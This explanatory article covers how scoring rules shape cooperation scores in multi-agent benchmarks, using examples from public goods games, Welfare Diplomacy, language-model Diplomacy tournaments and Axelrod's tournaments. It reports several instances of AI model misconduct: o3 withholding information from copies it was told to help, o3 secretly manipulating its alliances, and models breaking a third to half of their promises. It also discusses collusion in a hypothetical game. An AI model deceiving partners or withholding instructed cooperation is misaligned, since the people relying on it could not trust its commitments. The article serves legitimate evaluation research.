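# How scoring rules decide what multi-agent benchmarks measure as cooperation

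## What a cooperation score is made of

A multi-agent benchmark is a standard test in which several AI agents play a game together and an evaluator reports how well they cooperated, often as a single number. The games include modified board games, the prisoner's dilemma and negotiations in plain language. Much of this work belongs to Cooperative AI, a field that *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare.

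A cooperation score depends on both how the agents behaved and the scoring rule, meaning any rule that turns what happened in a game into a number, a label or a rank. Benchmark designers choose the rule, and a group that counts as cooperative under one rule can count as failing under another, even when its moves are the same.

### Games, payoffs and dilemmas

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is the number of points the player receives. Chess is a zero-sum game. A win is worth one point and a draw gives each side half a point, so the payoffs always add up to the same total and one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the total can vary with the players' actions. Two drivers deciding which side of the road to keep to are in a general-sum game, since both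 gain if they agree and both lose if they collide.

If two players have two actions each, and only the order in which they prefer the outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games. Dafoe and colleagues point out that in the overwhelming majority of them, the players have some common interest. Yet by their rough keyword count, papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning gave 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

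The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known general-sum game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tests language models on a version in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2. If both cooperate, each ends with 2 points, and if both defect, each ends with 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does, is called a social dilemma.

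Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency also come up in almost every argument about scoring. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only one in this dilemma is for both players to defect. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no player can be made better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-efficient, because both players could have had 2 by cooperating. The outcome in which the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0 is Pareto-efficient, because any alternative would leave the defector worse off. An outcome can therefore be Pareto-efficient without being fair. In a zero-sum game every outcome is Pareto-efficient, so the concept cannot distinguish between them.

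Equilibrium play and cooperation need not conflict. In the stag hunt, with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, two hunters who hunt a stag together get 1 each, a hunter who hunts hare gets 0, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. There are two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. An evaluator who gives marks for equilibrium play would have to pass both pairs, although the hare hunters get 0 each when they could have had 1.

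### The designer's choices

Between an empty page and a published score, the designer of a benchmark settles roughly six matters, in this order.

1. The payoffs, and when the game ends. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. A nine-round average would hide that.
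2. Whether points count, or only wins.
3. Which acts earn a high mark. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, rate agents by who earned more, and contrast this with an earlier benchmark that marked closeness to the best response in a Nash equilibrium.
4. How to add up the players' gains. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of broken promises, measures the group's welfare by total contributions in one game and by the smallest effort anyone made in another.
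5. Who the partners are: copies of the same agent, other agents, or a fixed cast. Partners matter because a "spoiler", in Shoresh and colleagues' word, can drag down everyone's score, and inside a single game the spoiler then looks no worse than its victims.
6. How results from many games become one ranking.

### One round, seven verdicts

A small example shows how far these choices reach. Four players hold 10 tokens each. Each decides how many to put into a common pot; the organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four, including those who put in nothing. Economists call this a public goods game. A player's payoff is

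10 − own contribution + (2 × pot) ÷ 4.

Suppose the contributions are 10, 10, 10 and 0. The 30 tokens in the pot are doubled to 60, and each player receives 15. The three contributors have nothing else, so they finish with 15 each. The fourth player still has the original 10 and finishes with 25.

Each token in the pot returns half a token to each of the four players, including the one who gave it. Giving a token therefore leaves the giver with 0.5 tokens less and the other three with 1.5 more in total. A player who cares only about their own payoff gives nothing, whatever the others do. Four such players end with 10 tokens each, while four who gave everything would end with 20 each.

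| Scoring rule | Verdict on the round |
|---|---|
| Share of players who contributed | 75% |
| Group's earnings against the best possible | 70 of 80, or 87.5% |
| Group's gain over no contributions, against the largest possible gain | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Smallest contribution | 0 |
| Highest payoff wins | The free-rider, 25 to 15 |
| Who played the Nash equilibrium strategy | Only the free-rider |
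| Is the outcome Pareto-efficient? | Yes |

All seven lines are correct. The last one holds because full contribution would raise three players from 15 to 20 but lower the free-rider from 25 to 20, and no other set of contributions leaves the free-rider with 25.

The two percentages for group earnings come from the same 70 tokens. If nobody had contributed, the group would have held 40 of a possible 80 tokens, so dividing earnings by the maximum would have given a score of 50% with no cooperation. *ToMPO* (2025), a paper on training language models to make strategic decisions, uses this kind of ratio for what it calls the cooperative outcome, and separately scores how close each decision comes to the individual optimum. In the four-player round, the free-rider would get the best individual score even though they alone caused the shortfall in the group score.

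### Relabelling behaviour and changing it

The four players' actions are the same in every line of the table. Rescoring means applying a new rule to an existing record of play, which takes only arithmetic. An incentive effect, by contrast, is a change in behaviour caused by telling agents about a different rule or training them on it.

Suppose the players learn in advance that only the highest payoff counts. Each token a player gives lowers that player's payoff by half a token and raises each rival's by the same amount, so a player who wants to win keeps all 10. If all four reason this way, the group's earnings fall from 70 to 40. Rescoring the original round by wins makes the free-rider the winner but does not show this drop.

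*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) shows that incentives can affect how many tasks language models complete together. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to complete tasks worth $10,000 in game money. Sending a piece cost and earned the sender nothing, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. A simple scripted policy completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, completed about 34. When the researchers paid senders a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared, o3's output rose by 190.7%, to roughly 100 tasks. The same bonus raised the output of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already reached 79% of the ceiling, by 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 4.7%, less than the uncertainty in its baseline.

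If the researchers had only added the bonus to the old games' results afterwards, every sender's recorded earnings would have risen, but the number of completed tasks would have stayed the same. The jump in o3's output also does not show that 17% of the ceiling was a wrong description of how o3 played without a bonus.

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number separates the effect of rescoring from the effect on behaviour more cleanly. It leaves every percentage, rank and equilibrium in the record unchanged, so the rescoring effect is zero by construction. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) scaled the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, with five commercial models and 10,000 games. The models' cooperation rates still shifted substantially, often in opposite directions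 for different models.

That result is not universal. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models learned how similar their co-player was to them, and scaling up all payoffs made no qualitative difference to their decisions. But models began to cooperate with less similar partners when the experiment raised the benefit to the other player without changing what the cooperator gives up. Han and colleagues' prompts also contained a story about a criminal interrogation and a line assigning each agent a cooperative or selfish persona, both of which stay the same as the payoffs grow. The two studies differ too much for either to refute the other. In either case, measuring the size of an incentive effect requires running new games, because records of old ones don't show it.

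When a designer announces a new scoring rule and also scores by it, the score can change because agents behave differently or because the same behaviour is scored differently. Separating these effects takes four scores, with play under the old rule and play under the new rule each scored both ways. Comparing the two scores for the same play shows the effect of the change in scoring, and comparing the two sets of play under one fixed scoring rule shows the effect of the change in behaviour.

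### Skill and willingness

We still need to say which property of an agent the score is supposed to describe. Dafoe and colleagues write about cooperative capabilities, which for individual agents are mostly cognitive skills: understanding what others want and will do, communicating, and making commitments that others can believe. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on a board game, adopts this idea and defines cooperative capabilities as skills that help agents reach the goals they share with others.

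A cooperative disposition is a willingness to give something up for others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Definitions differ on how much an actor must give up for an act to count as cooperation. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research on reputation, requires that the actor lose something and that the other party gain more than the actor loses. Each token in the four-player game meets this condition. According to *Banking on cooperation*, evolutionary biologists require only that the act benefit the recipient, often but not necessarily at the actor's expense. Passing on information at no loss to oneself, as in Yadav and colleagues' game, is cooperation only by the biologists' definition.

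A capability score should be based on outcomes, namely how much of the available joint gain an agent secures over many games and with many partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which describes a contest among language-model agents, defines cooperative intelligence along these lines. To measure disposition, a score should count how often an agent gives away tokens it could have kept, preferably at more than one level of loss to the giver. In the four-player game, for example, tripling the pot instead of doubling it reduces the giver's net loss per token from 0.5 to 0.25. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that cooperation in a public goods game rose with the multiplier in all three models it tested, so a contribution rate measured at a single multiplier reflects that multiplier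 as well as the agent's disposition. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring either property requires first working out which features of the situation matter, and then measuring those features independently.

Either score can mislead about the other property. A player who gives all 10 tokens may be generous, or may not have noticed that it gets back only half of each token. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli warns that cooperation caused by such strategic incompetence could give false reassurance. But competence alone does not explain how much models cooperate. Across the 25 models in Affonso's study, scores on coordination games ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, while cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%.

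Yadav and colleagues tried to separate unwillingness to cooperate from lack of skill. In one condition, software made all the requests for information, so the model mainly had to share. In another, software answered all the requests, so the model only had to ask and to submit finished tasks. Without automation, o3 reached 17% of the ceiling and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 31%. With sharing automated, o3 reached 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26%. With requests automated, o3 reached 15% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86%. An outcome score alone would not have distinguished o3's unwillingness to share from Gemini 2.5 Flash's lack of skill at requesting information and submitting tasks.

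The automated requests seem to have altered the situation as well as isolating a part of it. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary play, yet its performance fell from 50% of the ceiling to 17% when software made the requests. The result for o3 has separate support, because explicit talk of withholding or bargaining appeared in 39% of its recorded private reasoning and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

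A high disposition score is also not always desirable. An agent that cooperates in every prisoner's dilemma gets the maximum score for willingness, but it earns less than any opponent who defects. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, and asks for agents whose tendencies still produce mutual benefit when some other players try to exploit them.

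## Setting the payoffs and the end of the game: Diplomacy and its variants

An agent can show that it produces mutual benefit only if the game's payoffs and the way it ends make mutual benefit possible. The board game Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer published in 1959, illustrates this well because researchers have changed both and kept nearly everything else. Welfare Diplomacy, the variant by Mukobi and colleagues, allows all seven players to gain, which is impossible in the standard game.

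### One winner and 34 supply centres

In Diplomacy, each player runs one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, which are provinces that each let their owner keep one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and the other six powers with three each, which leaves 12 neutral. Players move in spring and autumn. In winter, a player who has gained centres may build units, and one who has lost centres must remove some. The first player to own 18 centres, a majority, wins.

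In *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 tournament of language models from the newsletter publisher Every, seven players submit their orders in secret, and the orders take effect together. Each unit has a strength of 1, plus 1 for every unit that supports it, and the stronger side takes the province. There is no luck, so a player who wants to expand usually needs another player's support. Players negotiate by message before they move in "full-press" games but cannot talk in "no-press" games.

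Players therefore cooperate often, but never to the benefit of all seven. An alliance has to end before the game does, unless its members settle for a draw, and while it lasts it works against everyone outside it. Mukobi and colleagues treat the standard game as zero-sum. If an evaluator measured cooperation by adding up the seven payoffs, seven models that kept every promise would score the same as seven that betrayed each other every year.

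### What a draw is worth

Whether Diplomacy is zero-sum depends on what players get if nobody reaches 18 supply centres. If a win earned one point and a game without a winner earned nothing, the total would be either one or zero, and turning a stalemate into a win would raise one player's score without lowering anyone else's. The website webDiplomacy keeps the total constant by dividing a fixed pot of points in every game. A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole pot. Otherwise the site uses one of two formulas, where P is the pot, m is the number of players still in the game and SC is a player's number of supply centres.

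- Draw-size scoring: each survivor receives P ÷ m.
- Sum-of-squares scoring: each survivor receives P × SC² ÷ (the sum of all players' SC²).

Draw-size scoring gives m players P ÷ m each, for a total of P. Sum-of-squares scoring also gives out P in total, because the squares in the numerators add up to the denominator. The table shows the results of both rules, and of a square-root rule that Mukobi and colleagues also considered, for a game that ended with five survivors.

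| Supply centres | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares | Square root of centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 40.0% | 3.16 |
| 8 | 20% | 25.6% | 2.83 |
| 6 | 20% | 14.4% | 2.45 |
| 5 | 20% | 10.0% | 2.24 |
| 5 | 20% | 10.0% | 2.24 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 12.91 |

The two webDiplomacy rules reward different kinds of aggression. If the leader takes a centre from the player in second place, draw-size scores stay the same, but under sum-of-squares scoring the leader's share rises from 40% to 47.3%, the victim's falls to 19.1%, and the other three players each lose a little. If the others instead eliminate one of the five-centre players, draw-size scoring raises every survivor's share from 20% to 25%.

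Researchers still use sum-of-squares scores. *DipLLM* (2025) tested a language model fine-tuned for no-press Diplomacy by having it play one power against six copies of an opposing agent. The model scored 23.0%, compared with the 14.3% that seven equal players would average. Because the scores in each game sum to 100%, the difference came out of its opponents' shares. The model won 22.3% of its games, survived without winning in 50.3% and was eliminated in the rest. An evaluator who counted only wins would treat those survivals as no better than eliminations.

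The game ends after a fixed number of turns, and each player scores the square root of their number of centres. This square-root rule makes the game general-sum, because the total score depends on how the centres are divided. The scores in the table total 12.91, but they would total 15.42 if six players held five centres each and the seventh held four. Each additional centre adds less to a player's score than the last. If one of two players with five centres takes one from the other, the taker gains 0.21 and the other loses 0.24, so a player with an even chance of winning or losing a centre scores higher on average by not taking the risk.

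Mukobi and colleagues rejected this rule because they suspected it would make peace too easy. Players could take the neutral centres and leave their armies in place to guard them. They would give up nothing by doing so, and nobody would have to trust anyone. Their reasoning about the incentives seems right to me, but they did not test it by running the game under this rule.

### Making armies expensive

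Welfare Diplomacy keeps the map and the combat, and changes three rules.

1. After each winter, players receive Welfare Points equal to their number of supply centres minus their number of units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, even if somebody has 18 centres.
3. Each player tries to collect as many Welfare Points as possible, and there is no winner.

A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year. The same player would earn three points with two units and five points with none. Players may disband units even when they have enough centres to support them, and points accumulate, so disarming early earns more points than disarming late. Disarming also leaves a player's centres open to any neighbour who still has an army.

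The variant had to meet three requirements. First, all players should be able to do better by working together, and doing so should be rational for each of them and take some skill. In game theory terms, some Nash equilibria should be better than others for at least one player and worse for nobody. Second, skilled play should rely more on abilities that help everyone than on betrayal or deals at someone else's expense. Third, the game should contain bargaining problems, in which players disagree about which efficient and stable outcome to choose and may all end up worse off if they fail to agree. Standard Diplomacy meets none of these requirements for the seven players as a group.

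### Disarmament on a toy board

The full map is too complicated for a proof, so Mukobi and colleagues prove their results on a much simpler one. Each player has one home centre with one unit in it, next to one neutral centre. The neutral centres all border each other. The players follow this plan:

1. On the first turn, every player takes the neutral centre next to home.
2. Nobody moves again until year k.
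3. In the winter of year k, everybody disbands all their units.
4. If a player departs from the plan, the others seize that player's centres, so that departing does not pay.

With at least six players and a game of T years, this plan is a Nash equilibrium for every k from 1 to T except T − 2 (Theorem 1). Every player does better if the group disarms a year earlier, and disarming in the first winter is Pareto-efficient unless the game lasts exactly three years. The plan is not an equilibrium at T − 2 because a player who cheats then has time to capture enough undefended centres to profit, while the others do not have time to retaliate.

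The punishment in step 4 is harder to carry out the earlier players disarm. If everyone waits until the last winter, the only deviation that matters is disbanding too soon, and the neighbours still have armies to walk into the empty centre. If everyone disarms in the first winter, a cheat can rebuild and attack players who have nothing to fight with. Those players have to notice, rebuild and coordinate. The equilibrium that is better for everyone therefore also requires more of the players, as intended in a test of cooperative skill.

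This argument has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. A Nash equilibrium takes the other players' threats as given, without requiring that they would still want to carry out a threat once somebody had cheated. Game theorists call that stricter condition subgame perfection. Armies reduce a player's Welfare Points, so each victim might prefer that another victim do the punishing. Theorem 1 shows that disarmament is stable if everyone expects cheating to be punished, but not that they should expect it.

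Theorem 2 describes a bargaining problem on a slightly different board with seven players, where two players border the same neutral centre and only one can have it. Giving it to either player, with everyone disarming in the first winter, is a Pareto-efficient Nash equilibrium, and each of the two prefers the equilibrium in which they get the centre. The paper predicts similar disputes on the real map, where Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey all have an interest in Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece. Both the peaceful equilibria and the bargaining problems are conjectures for that map.

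### The games of 2023

Mukobi and colleagues tested six language models that are now several generations old: GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. None was trained to play the game. Each received the rules, the state of the board and recent messages as text. Games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. Most games used more than three million tokens, so the researchers ran only five per condition.

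Their main score was root Nash welfare in self-play, with copies of one model playing all seven powers. This is the geometric mean of the seven players' Welfare Points per year. The ceiling came from a scripted policy that divided up the neutral centres in the first year, leaving Italy with four centres and everyone else with five, and then disbanded every unit. Its score was the seventh root of 5⁶ × 4, or about 4.84 points per player per year.

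GPT-4 scored highest, and both it and Claude 2.0 beat a policy that chose moves at random. Many of the agents did no better than random, and Claude Instant 1.2 came last. A model could score low without being warlike. Llama 2, for example, took no additional centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding units and rebuilding them.

Welfare was much lower when the models could not exchange messages, and it tended to rise as the researchers allowed more rounds of messages. The models' basic proficiency, a measure that includes the share of legal orders, hardly changed. This suggests that the messages helped the models cooperate rather than improving their basic ability to play the game.

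The researchers also ran standard Diplomacy and counted how often one player took a centre from another. These "stolen" centres were much more common in the standard game. In the five GPT-4 games of Welfare Diplomacy that the researchers read closely, the players took neutral centres, soon began to disband units and never rearmed. They also hardly bargained. When Austria and Turkey both wanted Bulgaria, Austria gave it up as soon as Turkey objected. The real map may well contain the disputes described in Theorem 2, but these games barely tested whether GPT-4 could resolve one.

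### Peaceful and defenceless

Self-play among peaceful agents cannot reveal whether they would defend themselves. For that, the researchers estimated exploitability, meaning how much a player or a small coalition can gain by abandoning the strategy everyone else follows. For a chosen set of possible coalitions, their formula is

exploitability = max over coalitions of [min over members of (member's points when the coalition exploits − the same player's points in ordinary self-play)].

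The difference in the inner brackets is what one member gains by switching. The minimum is the gain of the coalition member who gains least, and the maximum is the largest such value across coalitions. The result is therefore positive only if all members of some coalition gain by switching together. If no single player can gain by switching to another strategy, the original strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

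Finding the best possible alternative is too hard in a game this size, so the researchers built an exploiter and measured what it could gain. It began by playing exactly like the GPT-4 agent. Once the other players were down to ten units in total, or after three years if that came sooner, it attacked, using a policy that earlier researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for standard no-press Diplomacy. When an exploiter held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it returned to GPT-4's policy, disbanded its units and collected Welfare Points. Prompting a language model to exploit the others had worked much less well.

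One exploiter was enough to profit. Adding a second lowered the exploitability score, even though the pair conquered more of the map, because the two had to share it and the formula counts only the smaller gain. For example, if a lone exploiter gains 20 points and two exploiters gain 18 and 8, the pair's combined gain is 26, but the score falls from 20 to 8. A lower score for pairs therefore does not mean that the group resisted them better.

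The estimates are rough. They could be too low, since a better exploiter might have gained more. They could also be too high, because the researchers tried five single exploiters and five pairs in one game each, and taking the highest result favours whichever exploiter got lucky.

GPT-4's agents could score well on welfare and badly on exploitability because they habitually disbanded their units. Each disbanded unit earned them another point a year, and in self-play no one took the centre it had guarded. In the toy game, this would mean following the first three steps of the plan and leaving out the fourth. In one game, the exploiter played Germany and captured one of England's home centres. England, which had no units left, wrote that it was "heartening" to see all the powers, including Germany, upholding their non-aggression pacts. Austria wrote that it was worried about Germany's aggression,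 but in the same turn decided to disband its only unit.

### What else changed along with the payoffs

The difference in stolen centres between the two games is an incentive effect, but it is hard to say which change caused it. Welfare Diplomacy has different payoffs, a different ending and a new option to disband. The agents for the standard game used the same software, but their instructions left out the text about welfare. Even the name "Welfare Points" might encourage a model to be peaceful. A control with the same payoffs and a neutral name would have tested that.

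Part of the difference also arises because players without units can't capture centres, so fewer are stolen whenever players disarm, whatever their reasons.

Rescoring the old games would not help much. Players of standard Diplomacy normally keep about as many units as they have centres, so they would earn almost no Welfare Points however peacefully they played. Under sum-of-squares scoring, the players' scores in any game of Welfare Diplomacy would add up to 100%.

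Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) show in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that instructions alone can change how a model plays. They kept the rules and payoffs of standard Diplomacy and rewrote the prompt three times, more aggressively each time. The share of Mistral-Small's orders that told a unit to stay put fell from 58.9% to 45.8%, then 40.8% and finally 24.1%. Another small model, Devstral-Small, won three of ten games as France with the original prompt and nine of ten with the most aggressive one. Prompts affect some models more than others. In later games described in Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, GPT-5 was highly steerable, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without special prompting.

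GPT-4's play in the standard game further complicates the comparison, because there was very little conflict by human standards in the small number of games the researchers read. Players did discuss attacks on third parties, and Austria promised Russia a demilitarised zone in Galicia while planning to use the province as a base for an attack. But a model that is already peaceful when only one player can win is a poor test of how much Welfare Diplomacy would restrain an aggressive one.

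Mukobi and colleagues also say that they cannot yet measure the difference between cooperation and collusion. A welfare score could hide that difference. In a hypothetical game, six players agree to confine the seventh to a single centre, share the other 33 as evenly as they can, and disarm in the first winter. Root Nash welfare would be about 4.3, or 89% of the ceiling. An evaluator could not tell from that number alone whether six players had colluded against the seventh or all seven had divided the map peacefully but slightly imperfectly.

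### Seeking a draw when only one can win

Later tournaments with language models have mostly scored territory and victory instead of welfare. In Every's 2025 games, which drew on 18 models, the first power to own 18 centres won. Because only one power can win, cooperation is not as valid a strategy as betrayal through to the end of the game, although Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) calls the two "equally valid strategies". Anthropic's Claude models kept preferring peace, even when it meant certain defeat. OpenAI's o3 led a coalition to stop Gemini 2.5 Pro from winning, secretly protected Gemini from elimination, and then won.

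Under that rule, a Claude agent that sought a shared peace lost just as an agent that attacked and failed did. In Welfare Diplomacy, the same approach could have earned it a good score if nobody exploited it. Draw-size scoring would have helped it only in games without a winner, because only then do the survivors share the points. In the game that o3 won, the peaceful players would still have received nothing.

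Duffy and colleagues use a more gradual score. In their benchmark, the model under test plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, in 20 games that run to 1925 at the latest. Its score for a game is

years survived + supply centres at the end + years remaining when it won, if it won.

The scoring formula has no term for a draw. If years are counted from 1900, as the published scores suggest, an agent that negotiated peace among all seven powers and finished with five centres would score 25 + 5 = 30. That would place it second from last in the published results, between the two lowest models, which average 31.1 and 29.4. The leading model, o3, averages 41.2.

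The formula is not zero-sum, because an eliminated player loses years of survival that nobody else gains. It also adds little for a late victory: a player who wins in 1925 with 18 centres gets 43 points, while one who finishes that year with 17 centres and no win gets 42. Yet the prompt for choosing orders includes the instruction "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do," so the models were given a different objective from the one used to score them.

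Friendly relations may even have lowered o3's score. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on average. With messages, the gap was 0.65 points and no longer statistically significant. This is consistent with Duffy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take its allies' territory. The gap could also have shrunk because Kimi-K2, which often negotiated by threat, gained more from messaging than o3 did.

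GPT-4o separately judged whether models kept their promises. Over eight games each, the share of promises that models broke ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. All four models tested broke promises of support or joint attack most often, roughly 60–78% of the time. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes, so I would be careful about calling them all betrayal, as the paper does. The judge also counted failures to act, and these models often got their orders wrong, especially support orders. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) includes a test that could help here, in which a model plays against passive powers with negotiation switched off, to show whether it can play the game.

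Two more recent games show how much the scoring of a stalemate matters. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a running competition in which Claude plays all seven powers under prompts that the entrants write, a player wins outright by reaching 18 centres. If nobody does so before time runs out, players score by their share of the centres. Each survivor therefore scores something in a stalemate, but a player who gives a centre to an ally loses exactly what the ally gains. The game marks a broken pledge on the map as a "stab", with no stated deduction from the score.

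*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a Diplomacy-style game set in ancient China, with seven Claude Opus 4.6 agents. A player wins by holding 14 of the 27 centres, or the most centres after 20 rounds. If the leaders tie on centres, the one with the most armies wins, and the game is a draw only if they also tie on armies. Even if all seven agents stopped fighting, one would therefore usually win. The tie-break also discourages disarming, which Welfare Diplomacy rewards.

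Agents may also ignore a draw that the rules allow. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports 54 matches between 15 models in a two-player strategy game, where agreeing to peace ends the match in a draw. The players accepted peace once. Their prompt emphasized active victory, so the matches do not show whether the models tend to avoid peace or were following instructions. Repeating the matches with a prompt that gives the value of a draw would help distinguish these explanations.

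## Counting points or counting wins: the prisoner's dilemma tournaments

Diplomacy players learn how a draw is scored before they start, but an evaluator can also choose how to score a game after it ends. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the evaluator can credit each player with the points it earned or look only at which player earned more. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known tournaments in the study of cooperation and ranked the players by points. When later researchers ranked the players in some of the same matches by wins, the order changed almost completely.

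### Axelrod's first tournament

In 1979 Axelrod invited 14 researchers to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a program that defected alone got 5 points and its opponent got 0. If both cooperated, they got 3 each, and if both defected, they got 1 each. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, a fifteenth program that chose its moves by chance. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each. The entrants knew the number of rounds, and their goal under the rules was to collect as many points as possible over all their matches.

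The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points per match. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. He said it succeeded because it was "nice" (never the first to defect), quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy to understand. He also praised it for not trying to outscore its opponent.

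Tit-for-tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match. The gap between the players' scores changes only when one defects and the other cooperates, and it then moves 5 points in the defector's favor. Tit-for-tat opens by cooperating, so only the opponent can take the lead. In the next round tit-for-tat defects. If the opponent defects again, both get 1 point and the gap stays at 5. If the opponent cooperates, tit-for-tat catches up and goes back to cooperating. At the end of any match, it is either level or 5 points behind.

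### The same matches, ranked by wins

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the scores of the first tournament to count how often each program beat another. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit-for-tat.) The table shows six of the 15 programs, with wins, draws and losses counted from the match scores in their paper. Most labels are short for the names of the people who wrote the programs.

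| Program | Mean points | Rank by points | Won | Drawn | Lost | Rank by wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 504 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| T&C | 500 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S&R | 478 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 3 | Joint 3 |
| FE | 328 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1 | Joint 3 |
| JO | 304 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| RANDOM | 276 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 13 | Joint 13 |

Tit-for-tat ranks first by points and last by wins. Rapoport and colleagues write that FE won the most matches, 12, but the match scores show that FE won 10 and JO won 12. The error makes little difference to their argument, because both programs did badly on points. Across all 15 programs, the rank correlation between points and wins is −0.103, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scoring the matches as in chess, with half a point for a draw, would raise tit-for-tat only to joint 12th.

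JO's match with tit-for-tat shows how a program can win so many matches yet score so few points. JO played like tit-for-tat, except that it occasionally defected after the other player had cooperated. Tit-for-tat copied the defection, JO copied it back, and the two ended up defecting most of the time. JO won by 230 points to 225, though each could have scored 600.

Rapoport and colleagues counted the wins after the programs had played, so this is rescoring. If Axelrod had announced that only wins would count, the entrants could have submitted different programs. The obvious choice would have been a program that defects in every round, since no opponent can outscore it. Based on the program descriptions, Rapoport and colleagues suspect that most entrants were trying to win individual matches anyway.

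### The case for points

Rapoport and colleagues call total points an odd way to pick a winner, since nobody ranks football teams by goals scored or chess players by pieces captured. The comparison is weak because goals and captured pieces matter for helping to win the match, whereas the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma stand for what the players want. A shopkeeper who earns €230 while a rival earns €225 has done badly if both could have earned €600.

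Counting wins also hides what a cooperation score is supposed to measure. A match that ends 600–600 and one that ends 200–200 are both draws, so the 800 extra points that the first pair earned by cooperating don't count. If the aim is to do well rather than to beat someone else, Axelrod's point total is the better measure. Rapoport and colleagues partly concede this when they write that the most reasonable reading of "effectiveness" is a player's own expected payoff.

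Their stronger objection is that tit-for-tat's total depended heavily on which other programs had entered. The eight highest scorers were all nice in Axelrod's sense and earned about 600 points from each match against one another. Matches against the other programs therefore decided the order of the top eight, and two of those programs, Downing and Graaskamp, mattered so much that Axelrod called them "kingmakers". Tit-for-tat earned 597 points against Graaskamp, while T&C earned only 310. Tit-for-tat beat T&C by 61 points over the whole tournament, so T&C would have won if Graaskamp had not entered.

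### Two stages and the last two rounds

Rapoport and colleagues used the original match scores to test how much the tournament's format mattered. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five and put the group winners into a final, still ranking by points. They did this for all 756,756 possible divisions.

| Program | Reached the final | Won the contest |
|---|---|---|
| T&C | 41.4% | 30.0% |
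| S&R | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| NY | 41.5% | 10.2% |

Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only about a quarter of its finals, while T&C won nearly three-quarters. The eight nice programs together won 99.7% of the contests, so Axelrod's broader conclusion that nice programs do well holds up much better under the changed format than tit-for-tat's first place does.

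T&C's advantage came from the end of its matches. It beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which is the result if both cooperate for 198 rounds and T&C defects in the last two. T&C gets 594 + 5 + 1 and tit-for-tat gets 594 + 0 + 1. S&R beat tit-for-tat by the same score. T&C and S&R count as nice only if we overlook those last two rounds.

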